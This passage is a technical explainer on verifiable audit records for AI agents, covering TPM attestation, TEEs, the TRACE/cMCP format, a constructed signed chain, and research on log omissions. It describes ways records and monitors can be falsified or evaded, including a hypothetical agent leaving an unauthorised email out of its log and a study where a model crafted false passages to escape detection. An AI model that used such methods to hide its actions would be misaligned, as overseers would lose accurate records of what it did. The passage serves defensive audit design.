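A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, found in most modern computers, that stores keys and keeps a record of how the machine started. Together with a procedure called measured boot, it can tie a signing key to a particular recorder:

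1. When the machine starts, the TPM sets its registers to a known value. Software can't write to a register directly. It can only extend it, which replaces the register's value with `H(old value || hash of the next program)`.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader and extends the register before starting it. The boot loader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel does the same for the recorder.
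3. When the operator first sets up the recorder, the TPM creates a signing key with a rule attached. The TPM will use the key only if the register holds the value that the approved software produces.
4. From then on, the recorder asks the TPM to sign its checkpoints.

If the administrator installs a recorder that skips 203.0.113.7, the register will hold a different value and the TPM won't sign. The administrator can't move the key elsewhere, either. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft that proposes anchoring agents' identities in TPMs, describes a TPM's manufacturer-certified key as impossible to extract, clone or transfer.

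But the register shows only what the machine loaded. An administrator can start the approved recorder and then alter it in memory without changing the register. The rule on the key also depends on the machine's state, not on which program requests a signature, so another program with administrator rights could get the TPM to sign a false checkpoint.

A security update to the kernel changes the expected value, so somebody has to approve the new value before the recorder can sign again. If the operator can do this alone, they can also approve a recorder that falsifies records.

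### Isolating the recorder from its host

A recorder can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected memory that model providers can use for confidential inference. But a recorder is harder to isolate than a model because it has to observe events outside itself. If the TEE contains only the program that signs the records, the administrator's kernel still supplies the events and can omit or invent them.

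An operator can run the agent, its kernel and the recorder in a single protected virtual machine, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. This keeps out the host's administrator, but not someone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine should therefore have no administrator login, and the attestation has to cover everything the machine loads. The agent also needs to run without administrator rights, or it could alter the recorder.

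The alternative is to run a gateway inside a TEE, as cMCP does. A gateway is simpler to isolate, but it records only the calls that pass through it.

In both designs, the host still controls the power and the disk. After the log reaches record 500, the host can restart the recorder from an old copy of the disk that ends at record 400, and the log loses the last hundred records. A witness that holds a checkpoint for record 500 would detect the loss. The host can also switch the recorder off. If the recorder sends checkpoints on a fixed schedule, even when nothing happens, a missing checkpoint reveals the interruption but not what the agent did during it.

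### Attester, verifier and relying party

An auditor can't inspect the protected machine directly, so they depend on remote attestation. RFC 9334, the IETF's description of remote attestation, divides it among three roles. The attester is the machine that provides evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide whether to trust the machine.

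In the constructed case, the auditor is the relying party, and the procedure might run as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the machine that runs the recorder.
2. The machine's processor signs a report containing the nonce, a hash of the loaded software and a hash of the recorder's public key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and checks the software's hash against a list of approved recorders. It then signs its conclusion.
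4. The auditor accepts records signed with the recorder's key.

The report has to include the public key, because otherwise the operator could attest an honest machine and sign the records on another one.

The list of approved recorders is just as important. An operator who runs the verifier or writes the list can approve any recorder. If the vendor supplies the hash, the auditor learns only that the machine loaded the file the vendor named. It is better if the recorder's source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets the same hash.

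Auditors usually arrive months after the actions were recorded, when they can no longer challenge the machine in the state it was in then. Someone therefore has to request the attestation at the time of recording and have the result timestamped. The witness that countersigns the log's checkpoints is well placed to do this.

The records themselves can also be part of the evidence. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. Records in this format can be included in evidence under RFC 9334 and can also be sent to a SCITT transparency service.

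### Inside a TRACE record

Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is a format that combines an attestation with claims about an agent's session. Its roles come from RFC 9334, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1*, gives an example record for a payments agent, and its claims have very different kinds of support:

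| Claim | Content in the example | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP and a hash of the loaded software | The processor |
| `cnf` | The public key for checking the record | The processor, if its report includes the key |
| `policy` | A hash of the rules, and the mode "enforce" | The processor for the hash, if measured at startup; software for the mode |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the transcript, and a count of three calls | The attested software |
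| `model` | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hash of its weights | Software |
| `subject` | The agent's name | The system that assigns identities |
| `data_class` | "confidential" | Whoever labelled the data |
| `build_provenance` | How the software was built | The build service |
| `appraisal` | "affirming" | The verifier |
| `transparency` | A link to a public registry | The registry |
| `iat` | The time of issue | The machine's clock, unless another source confirms it |

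The processor signs only a short report, which can show that a key belongs to the approved software. The software signs the full record with that key. If the software works correctly, the count of three tool calls is probably right, because the software handled the calls itself. The hash of the model's weights is much weaker evidence, because neither the gateway nor its processor has access to the weights when an agent uses Claude over the internet.

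The time of issue in the example converts to 23 June 2025, but the registry link is dated 23 June 2026 and the model's version is dated October 2025. This is presumably a slip in an invented example, but a valid signature would not show that the date it covers is correct.

*cMCP* is TRACE's reference implementation. At startup, it includes a hash of the operator's policy in the hardware's report. Inside the TEE, it checks each tool call against the policy, then allows, blocks or redacts the call and adds the decision to a hash chain. By default, it signs one TRACE record at the end of each session.

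Siddique (2026) says in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the record currently covers only what happens at the gateway, and that extending it to the tool's own server is future work. In the constructed case, the record could show that the agent requested a pull request through the gateway. It would not include `npm update && npm test`, because the harness runs that command itself.

An auditor also has to check how the operator configured cMCP. In "silent" mode, cMCP evaluates the policy but doesn't block or log anything. The operator sets the mode in a configuration file, and the documentation lists tampering with the runtime configuration among the risks that the current phase doesn't eliminate. When cMCP selects the hardware automatically, it looks for a TEE, then for a TPM, and otherwise falls back to ordinary software. A record made in software alone can still have a valid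 signature, so the auditor should reject any record that lacks a genuine hardware report.

The project has tested its verifier on real reports from an AMD machine in Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine in Google's, according to Siddique. It has not yet validated the TPM option in the same way.

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). In August 2026, OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which will provide neutral governance while the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work (Linux Foundation, 2026). The announcement gives a figure of nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but not the number of organisations that use TRACE to audit agents. OPAQUE introduced the format as a draft in June and warned that it might change before version 1.0.

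Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, proposes keeping the record format open while companies charge to vouch for the records. He concedes that this could concentrate trust in a few companies, and that a format tends to drift toward the needs of its largest implementer. Neutral governance reduces the risk of drift but does less about the concentration of trust, because an auditor still has to choose a verifier and trust its conclusion.

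### An intact recorder can still be wrong

An attestation can't rule out a bug in the approved software. If the recorder missed connections over IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, every attestation would still match the approved hash, and every log would omit those connections. An auditor could look for such bugs by reviewing the source code and testing the recorder with known events.

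Attestation also doesn't prove that a policy is the right one, as Siddique notes. The hash in a TRACE record shows which rules the gateway loaded, but a rule that lets the agent connect anywhere also has a valid hash.

As with confidential inference, attestation means the auditor trusts the chip maker instead of the operator. For most disputes this is an improvement, because the chip maker has no interest in whether an employer's agent opened a connection. But AMD and Intel have an interest in TRACE's success, since it creates demand for their hardware.

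Physical access is a bigger problem if the employer keeps the server in its own building, because researchers have published physical attacks that defeat attestation on fully patched AMD and Intel systems. Running the recorder on a rented machine in a cloud provider's data centre would be safer. The provider would have physical access but little reason to falsify the log, unless it was also the agent's vendor.

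## How would an auditor check a whole chain?

Suppose the employer in the constructed case has arranged for four different parties to sign the evidence. The user's phone signs the request, and the model provider signs the model's reply. An outside company operates a gateway that signs each shell command before it runs. The server is a protected virtual machine whose attested software includes a kernel recorder and a small launcher. The harness can't start a shell itself, so it sends each command to the gateway. The launcher runs only commands that arrive with a gateway record.

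An authorization server outside the employer has issued a grant that permits running npm in `/srv/app` and connecting to the package registry from 11:15 to 12:15. The employer keeps all the records in one hash tree, and a witness countersigns a checkpoint every hour.

The four records for the connection to 203.0.113.7 might look like this. They are constructed, with invented and shortened hashes:

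```
INSTRUCTION RECORD   hash a1f0...
  text        "Update the dependencies and run the tests in /srv/app"
  grant       hash 77e2...
  time        11:19:40
  parent      none
  signed by   the user's phone

MODEL RECORD         hash b27c...
  input       hash 6e19...
  output      call-1: shell, "npm update && npm test", /srv/app
  time        11:20:05.0
  parent      a1f0...
  signed by   the model provider

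GATEWAY RECORD       hash c3d8...
  command     call-1: "npm update && npm test", /srv/app
  time        11:20:05.1
  parent      b27c...
  signed by   the gateway company

KERNEL RECORD        hash d45e...
  4100  started by the launcher   sh -c "npm update && npm test"
  4101  started by 4100           npm update
  4127  started by 4101           node postinstall.js
                                  in node_modules/example-pkg
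  4127  connect 203.0.113.7       11:20:45
  parent      c3d8...
  signed by   the recorder
```

The instruction record resembles the one in the IETF draft *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), in which the user signs the permitted scope, its limits, a validity period and a hash of the operator's stated instructions. The signed receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent acts. According to the draft, anyone can then use the public log to prove that the operator departed from those instructions. But the log contains only what the operator promised, so an auditor also needs evidence of what the operator sent to the model. In this chain, the provider supplies that evidence.

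### Eight checks

The auditor works through the chain in this order:

1. **Get the keys and the checkpoint from outside the employer.** The provider and the gateway company publish their public keys, and the user can show theirs on the phone. The chip maker publishes the certificates for the attestation, which in turn covers the recorder's key. The witness supplies the noon checkpoint.
2. **Check the encodings and signatures.** The auditor converts each record to its canonical form, recomputes its hash and verifies its signature.
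3. **Check the parent hashes.** The kernel record must contain `c3d8...`, the gateway record `b27c...` and the model record `a1f0...`.
4. **Check inclusion and consistency.** If the log had 48,210 entries at noon, the inclusion proof for each record needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. A consistency proof from the noon checkpoint to the latest one shows that the employer has only added entries since.
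5. **Compare the arguments.** The command must be the same in the provider's record, the gateway's record and the arguments of process 4100. The user's sentence must appear in the full input, and that input must hash to `6e19...`.
6. **Check the grant.** It must match the hash in the instruction record, cover the action and have been in force at the time.
7. **Check the recorder's attestation.** It must show approved software and the recorder's public key, and it must date from the machine's current start-up.
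8. **Follow the connection back.** Process 4127 leads to 4101, then to 4100, the gateway's command, the model's output and the user's request.

An auditor has to find out who controls each signing key, because several keys may belong to one party. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), for example, describes a system for recording tool calls that derives five signing keys from one master seed. Whoever has the seed can sign with all five.

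The user, rather than a professional witness, can supply the outside copy of the checkpoint. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the verifier recomputes the hashes of a session's records and compares them with any signed checkpoint the user has filed.

If a record is missing, the parent-hash check fails, and nobody can trace the later steps back to their origin. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proves this formally for chains of agents. Without the model record, for example, the auditor could still trace the connection back to the gateway's command, but couldn't tell whether the model or somebody at the employer wrote it.

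Comparing arguments across records can reveal false records that signatures miss. Zhao and colleagues point out that the hash chain Dai and colleagues tested missed all 28 false records that aider wrote, while a log kept outside the harness flagged them all. The comparison works only if the records contain the arguments. Zhao and colleagues note that the minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

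A grant can also change while a command is running. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) says that auditing must treat authorization as a "time-evolving state". If the user had withdrawn the grant at 11:20:30, the command would have started with permission but opened the connection without it. The auditor therefore needs the authorization server's log of withdrawals as well as the grant.

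The verifier sends a nonce because an old attestation can make a compromised machine look sound. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a flaw in this step in an open-source verifier's reference code. The same paper also puts a recorded action into the data that the TPM signs, which connects the action to the machine's state more directly than an attestation made at start-up does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) similarly uses a fresh attestation for each request, containing a hash of the user's input and the agent's response.

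| Check | What it establishes | Whose honesty or key it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and checkpoint | The auditor is using values that the employer didn't supply | Whoever supplied the keys; the witness |
| Encodings and signatures | The holder of each key signed exactly these contents | Each signer has kept its key private |
| Parent hashes | Each record existed, unchanged, before a later record cited it | Nobody's, beyond the signatures |
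| Inclusion and consistency | The log contained all four records by noon, and the employer has removed nothing since | The witness |
| Arguments | The provider, gateway and recorder reported the same command | At least one of the three reported it truthfully |
| Grant | The authorization server had given this permission and not withdrawn it | The authorization server and its log |
| Attestation | The machine loaded an approved recorder that controls this key | The chip maker, the verifier and whoever approved the software |
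| Path to the instruction | A script started by `npm update` opened the connection | The recorder and the launcher |

In the constructed case, all four records are genuine and the path is complete. The address 203.0.113.7 doesn't appear in the user's request, the model's output or the command. An installation script in `example-pkg` opened the connection to it, but the grant allowed connections only to the registry. If the authorization server's log is complete and contains no wider grant, this connection disproves any claim by the employer that the agent's commands stayed within their permissions. Zhao and colleagues explain that the employer would need evidence about every connection to support such a claim.

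### Four attempts to falsify the chain

That afternoon, the employer edits the command's arguments in the gateway record so that it reads only `npm test`. The gateway's signature then fails, and the parent hash in the kernel record and the noon checkpoint no longer match.

A change made before the gateway signs is harder to catch. If the harness replaces the model's command and the gateway signs whatever it receives, all the signatures, hashes and proofs will still be valid. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing the arguments in the command the provider signed with those in the command the gateway signed. The gateway could prevent this by checking the provider's signature first and refusing any command that isn't in the signed reply.

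The eight checks would not catch a forged tool result, because none of the four records contains a result. Suppose a test fails, but the harness sends the model output showing that every test passed. The model reports success to the user, and the provider correctly signs a reply based on a false input. If the recorder also logged exit codes, the auditor could see that `npm test` had ended with an error. But the harness could still delete a warning from the output of a command that ended normally, and nobody could detect that unless the launcher had hashed the output.

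When the result comes from an outside service, the service can sign it. If the service doesn't, *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes two ways for an untrusted machine to prove what it received:

- With a web proof, a notary certifies a transcript of the encrypted connection. The overhead is about two to five times an ordinary call.
- With a proxy in protected hardware, the call takes about as long as usual, but the proxy can read the request and the reply.

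Both methods assume that the service is honest. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a record that the caller and the agent can both sign, so that neither can later produce a different version alone. This adds no protection if the operator holds both keys.

Suppose the employer runs the authorization server itself. It notices the connection and creates a second grant, backdated to 11:15, that allows connections to any address. If it adds this grant to the log at 15:00, the inclusion check fails because the grant is not in the tree that the witness countersigned at noon. If it adds the grant at 11:40, before the noon checkpoint, all inclusion and signature checks pass. The auditor could still reject the second grant if the policy recognises only the grant named in the instruction record, which the user's phone signed at 11:19:40.

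A more general solution is to block each action until an outside party has its record. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that doesn't open a new HTTPS connection until a ledger outside the device has accepted the record of it. The system lets file accesses, DNS queries and unencrypted web requests proceed before their records are accepted, so an intruder who takes over the recorder could still erase the last few seconds of those records.

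If the employer holds the recorder's key, then before noon it can write a kernel record that omits the connection, sign it and put it in the log in place of the genuine one. Nearly all the checks will pass. The attestation check should fail, because the auditor should accept only recorder software that creates its key inside the protected machine and never releases it. If the approved software lets the employer load a key from outside, this check also passes and the false record goes undetected.

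Airlock's ledger accepts entries from whoever holds a certain key, but the key alone doesn't show which software wrote them. To address this, Airlock begins each chain with an attestation that contains a hash of the key's certificate and a hash of an identifier for the machine's current start-up. Every later entry includes the same identifier. Airlock's designers, Abdollahi and colleagues, accept that someone who breaks into the recorder can then add false entries, but say the intruder can't change existing ones.

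Some systems leave the recorder's key with the operator by design. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for scientific computing clusters. AEGIS runs a program on each machine that signs bundles of system-call evidence about the agent's behaviour. The design assumes that the cluster's defenders control the recorder and the verifier. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the team implemented. But in a dispute between a researcher and the cluster's owner, the signatures couldn't show whether the owner had falsified a bundle.

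### Signed links and inferred links

A parent hash proves that the parent record existed in its present form before someone signed the record that cites it, but not that the event in the parent record caused the later one. The three links in the constructed chain therefore differ in strength.

**From the instruction to the model's output.** The provider may copy the parent hash from the harness without reading the instruction. The auditor gets better evidence by finding the user's sentence in the input whose hash the provider signed. This proves that the model received the instruction. The auditor still has to infer that the instruction led to the command, which is easy here because the two match closely. The inference would be much less certain if the same input contained poisoned release notes.

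When only the agent's software signs this link, an auditor cannot be sure even of the input the model received. Raucle's *Cryptographic Provenance for AI Workflows* (2026) presents a vendor's draft standard in which each signed record, from the user's input to the tool call, contains the hashes of its parent records. Raucle acknowledges that a compromised agent could record one input and send the model another.

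The link from the model's output to the tool call is the strongest. The provider and the gateway signed the same command with the same call identifier, and the gateway's record contains the hash of the provider's record.

**From the tool call to the system call.** The kernel record contains the gateway record's hash because the launcher reported to the recorder that process 4100 belonged to the gateway's command. The auditor can't confirm this by calculation and has to rely on the attested software. Linking process 4100 to the connection relies on a rule that everything a process starts belongs to the same tool call.

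Slides from a talk at the MCP Dev Summit recommend this method. For each request, software writes one kernel table entry linking a process to the request's identifier. The slides describe the result as "full syscall attribution across the entire process tree for free". That is a fair description of the constructed case, where the recorder observed every process start between the shell and the connection, but it doesn't apply to effects outside the process tree.

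Suppose the installation script had instead added a line to a schedule file, and `cron` had opened the connection at 12:20. The recorder would have to link the script to the connection through labels on files, as AgentLoupe does. Bao and colleagues call such links "definitive", but the links' error rate is unknown. A signature doesn't show how strong a link is, so the recorder should note how it found each one, for example through a process start or a labelled file.

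### Has anyone built the whole chain?

As of November 2026, no published system appears to sign all four kinds of record, though a company may have built one privately. *KYA* (2026) describes a logging layer that stores prompts, responses, tool calls and approvals in one sequence protected by a shared secret key, but its list of record types doesn't include kernel events.

| System | Instruction | Model output | Tool call | Operating-system events | Who signs |
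|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLoupe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Raucle | Hash only | Hash only | Hash only | No | The agent |
| KYA | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed | Nobody; a shared key protects the log |
| AEGIS | No | No | No | Yes | The operator's recorder |
| Airlock | No | No | No | File and network operations | An attested virtual machine |

AgentLoupe comes closest to covering the whole chain, but an administrator can edit its output. Raucle signs the first three steps with a single key that belongs to the party under audit.

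Airlock has the strongest protection against the operator. It runs the agent in one protected virtual machine and the recorder in another, so the agent can't alter the log even if it takes over its own machine's kernel. In the constructed case, Airlock would prove which policy was in force and that the agent's machine had opened a connection to 203.0.113.7. Its listed records wouldn't identify the script, the tool call or the instruction behind the connection.

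Airlock could probably be extended to cover the model's replies. Its supervisor must be able to read the agent's requests, because it replaces the fake access keys in them with real ones, so it could also hash the requests and the replies. But the hashes would show only what reached Airlock, and the provider would still have to sign the replies to vouch for them. The auditor would also have to trust Microsoft, which runs the ledger and employs four of Airlock's eight designers.

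Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock on a development board that imitates the processor features it needs, because no commercial chip had them yet. File performance and delays for small network messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by at least half.

Some of the missing parts would be fairly easy to add. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes adapters of 217 and 543 lines that record tool calls and permission decisions in two open-source harnesses, which also needed smaller changes. In an example from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, a tool called nono already keeps a signed record of decisions about commands and network access.

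Work on a common format is less advanced. Birkholz and colleagues said in slides for the IETF's 125th meeting that the IETF had no standard for verifiable agent records that work across vendors. The draft architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz combines existing standards for attestation and transparency logs. It could use the conversation format that Birkholz's team proposed, but it is not a working system.

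In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed a broader set of twenty ways to monitor, verify and control deployed AI models and found a similar gap. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari considers them ready only when the organisation deploying the model cooperates, which an auditor investigating that organisation can't assume.

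## Can a chain pass every check and still leave actions out?

A chain can pass every check and still leave actions out, because each of the eight checks tests a record that the auditor has received, and none can detect an action that nobody recorded. If the employer in the constructed case also ran the agent on a second server, with no gateway and no kernel recorder, and the agent sent a customer list to a stranger from there, the four records for the connection to 203.0.113.7 would still verify, and so would the log that contains them.

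In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their proofs concern claims about many actions. A firm might claim, for example, that all the external emails with attachments its agent sent in March complied with the approval policy. Before anyone reads a record, the claim has to specify the version of the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no record could settle it. For a claim that does specify them, there are three possible verdicts:

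- *Contradicted* means the records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period.
- *Supported* means there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and that each one complied.
- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

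### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, `a` and `b`, and the authorization server had issued a grant for each. In a different March it also sent email `c`, without a grant, and left it out of its log:

```
                 World 1      World 2
emails sent      a, b         a, b, c
grants issued    a, b         a, b
agent's log      a, b         a, b
claim            true         false
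```

Zhao and colleagues call each possible history, together with its records, a world. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The agent's log is the same in both worlds, so a rule that reads it must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Their lemma covers any two worlds with the same records where the claim is true in one and false in the other.

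The proof doesn't depend on how sophisticated the rule is. An experienced investigator and a language model would both be reading the same log.

Soundness is a demanding standard, though, because the rule must be right in every possible world, however unlikely. The lemma rules out a guarantee, but an auditor with good reason to think omissions are rare could still treat the agent's log as useful evidence. Financial auditors routinely work with samples and with thresholds for which errors matter, and Zhao and colleagues consider neither.

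### Coverage, authorization and integrity

Suppose that, whatever the agent did in March, it could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Then no sound rule can return "supported". If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have taken the extra action and left it out of its log. The auditor would read the same records but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies. An auditor who reads only the operator's records is always in this position.

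The authorization result applies to policies under which a person must approve each action together with its details. Suppose the server recorded that Alvarez approved an email to the firm's lawyer, but didn't record which document was attached. The record would be the same if Alvarez had approved a different document. No sound rule can return "supported" if the independent records lack an approval for even one action or omit a detail the policy requires.

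The last result shows that a log can be intact but incomplete. Omitting an email changes neither the entries that the operator signed nor the checkpoint that covers them, so signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses all verify whether or not the agent sent the email. They can't justify "supported" unless some independent record would have shown the missing email.

Zhao and colleagues present these as necessary conditions. Supporting a claim also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

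### Why it is easier to contradict a claim

A single email can disprove the March claim. If the records show that the agent sent it, and the complete grant log has no grant that covers it, the claim is false no matter how many other emails complied or how many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation.

Contradiction also requires one complete record, the grant log. This log is usually easier to get than a complete record of actions, because the authorization server issues every grant itself and can log them without monitoring other systems.

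In the constructed email case, the mail gateway lists a fourth email that is missing from the agent's signed log and has no grant on the authorization server. Zhao and colleagues return "undecidable" rather than a violation, because people also use the account that sent it, so the gateway's record doesn't show that the agent was the sender. The auditor could decide the case if the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it. The email would contradict the claim if the agent sent it, and would be outside the claim's scope if a person did.

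The verdict on tx-23, the email that had only a confirmation in the chat window, was "contradicted" because the gateway's record showed the delivery and the agent's own log entry showed that the agent had sent it. Without that log entry, tx-23 would have been undecidable too. So an operator can benefit from an omission even when an independent record exists, unless that record also identifies the sender. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend that the gateway record the sending program.

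### Do the assumptions hold?

The proofs rely on a simplified model of who can do what. Each of its assumptions can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What is then unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The audited party may omit actions but never invents one | A faulty or hijacked harness writes false entries | A contradiction that relies on the agent's own log |
| Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them | A recorder drops events when too many arrive at once | Any verdict that relies on the lost events |
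| The audited party can't change those records | The gateway's staff work for the same firm as the agent's | Both "supported" and "contradicted" |
| An approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder | Somebody steals the account | "Supported" |

These failures could undermine the firm verdicts, including contradictions, but they don't weaken the impossibility results. Dropping an assumption only adds possible worlds, so any claim that was undecidable before remains undecidable.

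Zhao and colleagues made up the records in their case and say they haven't tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the evidence, re-signing the shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. Nobody appears to have run this test, but the experiments in *Hearsay* answer part of the same question, which is how well a second record exposes omissions in practice.

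### Testing a second record

Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from production systems using synthetic data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. The team collected 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they ran on only three of the harnesses.

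The sandbox kept a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. One part copied every request to the model and every reply. The other recorded the processes that started, their exit codes, and the files that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Text found only in the ledger pointed to an omission, and text found only in the harness's record pointed to an invention or a change.

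The first test used the 28 records that aider had falsified, half by leaving out a reply from the model and half by adding a claim that every test had passed. Zhao and colleagues cite this test as evidence that a hash chain flagged none of these records, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them. The original paper confirms both numbers. But this was the easiest of the team's tests, because the team had made the changes itself and knew what to expect. It also covered only one harness.

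The later tests used copies of records in which the team had removed, changed or added one passage:

| Records | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the exemptions named beforehand; 1 under all exemptions |
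| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the most convincing because the team committed the rules before the records existed. In the DeepSeek test, they wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the false alarms. Most of those alarms had one harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness never sends back to the model. Omissions were among the easier changes to catch, with 43 of 44 detected in the DeepSeek records and 29 of 30 in the GPT-5.5 records.

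The comparison also flagged 15 of the unaltered GPT-5.5 records for tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. To confirm that the rules weren't too lenient, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from the wrong run, and the program flagged all of them.

They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false passages that would escape detection. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained each sentence. A one-line fix that let each ledger entry account for only one passage stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from cline.

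### Can a careful reader spot the gap?

Without the ledger, model readers did much worse. When Dai and colleagues showed them 115 altered records and the 115 originals, one at a time, the results were:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

Omissions were harder still to detect. Sonnet 5 judged aider's record of the run unfaithful in 7 of the 14 cases with a missing reply, but also in 5 of 13 cases where the record was faithful. DeepSeek did so in 8 of the 14 incomplete cases and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Neither model could tell the two kinds apart. This is expected from the lemma, since even an excellent reader can't detect an omission that leaves no trace.

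Using the same records, the three models correctly named the fault in 74 to 91% of the Sonnet 5 runs. However, they overstated the share of their citations that rested on something besides the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to summarise an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of how well the log supports the summary.

### What the second record missed

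The ledger can also miss false tool results. If a harness shows the model a false result and records the same result, the record will match the copies of the model's traffic. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them. The recorded exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. Exit codes work for tests because a failed test ends with an error. They wouldn't reveal that a harness had deleted a line from a document before passing it to the model.

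In the DeepSeek runs, the comparison also had no text to compare when a reply consisted only of a command under 20 characters, such as `npm test`. A limit like this prevents false matches on common short phrases, but an operator who knew about it could keep commands short.

The ledger is independent of the harness but not of the operator, who runs the sandbox. To check the ledger, the team retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. An auditor could use such copies to check a dishonest operator's ledger, as long as the provider keeps them and the operator hasn't opted out of storage. But the provider doesn't see which processes ran or which files changed, so it can't confirm that part of the ledger.

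The team also kept the harness from bypassing the ledger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the only way out of the sandbox was through the program that logged the model traffic, and no connection to anywhere else succeeded. This may be harder on a company's ordinary servers, where agents need to reach package registries, databases and other services. The runs were also short, so they don't show how well the comparison works on a days-long task. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the ledger needs to be only about 1.08 times the size of the records it checks.

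### Receipts that never arrive

In Sello, the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it. These receipts give the agent's owner a second record that the operator doesn't control. Figuera describes two ways this record can still be incomplete.

If the agent never calls a service that signs receipts, the log is empty, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere. Figuera calls this the protocol's most fundamental limitation and doesn't solve it.

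An owner's search can also miss receipts. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log has returned every matching receipt. If the log holds twenty receipts for a token and returns ten, all ten will verify. Receipts may be missing from the results because the log's operator is withholding them, the search index doesn't contain them, or they are in another log. The index problem already affects Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, because Rekor doesn't index the field owners use to look up their receipts.

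Figuera proposes three remedies for incomplete searches:

1. The log signs a statement that the receipts it returned are all the matching ones, up to a stated log size. A false statement is still possible, but if a withheld receipt later turns up, the owner can prove that the log lied.
2. The owner downloads the whole log and searches it directly. At 467 bytes per receipt, 100 million receipts come to about 47 GB, which an auditor could manage but few owners would bother with.
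3. Services submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner searches them all. A receipt then stays hidden only if every log that has it withholds it.

Crosby and Wallach's history tree is a stronger form of the first remedy. It lets a log's operator prove that no matching entry was left out, so the owner doesn't have to rely on a signed promise. None of these remedies helps if a service never issued a receipt.

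### Choosing a remedy

The methods for detecting missing actions cover different gaps, so an auditor would usually want several:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second writer | Actions that reached it but aren't in the operator's log | Actions that never reached it |
| An unavoidable gateway | Every action of the kind it handles | Other kinds of action |
| Reconciliation in both directions | Entries missing from either record | Actions missing from both |
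| Sequence numbers | Entries deleted between two others | Actions that never got a number, and entries deleted from the end |
| Heartbeats | Periods when the agent or recorder went silent | Actions elsewhere while the heartbeats continue |
| Authenticated query results | Receipts that a search left out | Receipts that nobody issued |

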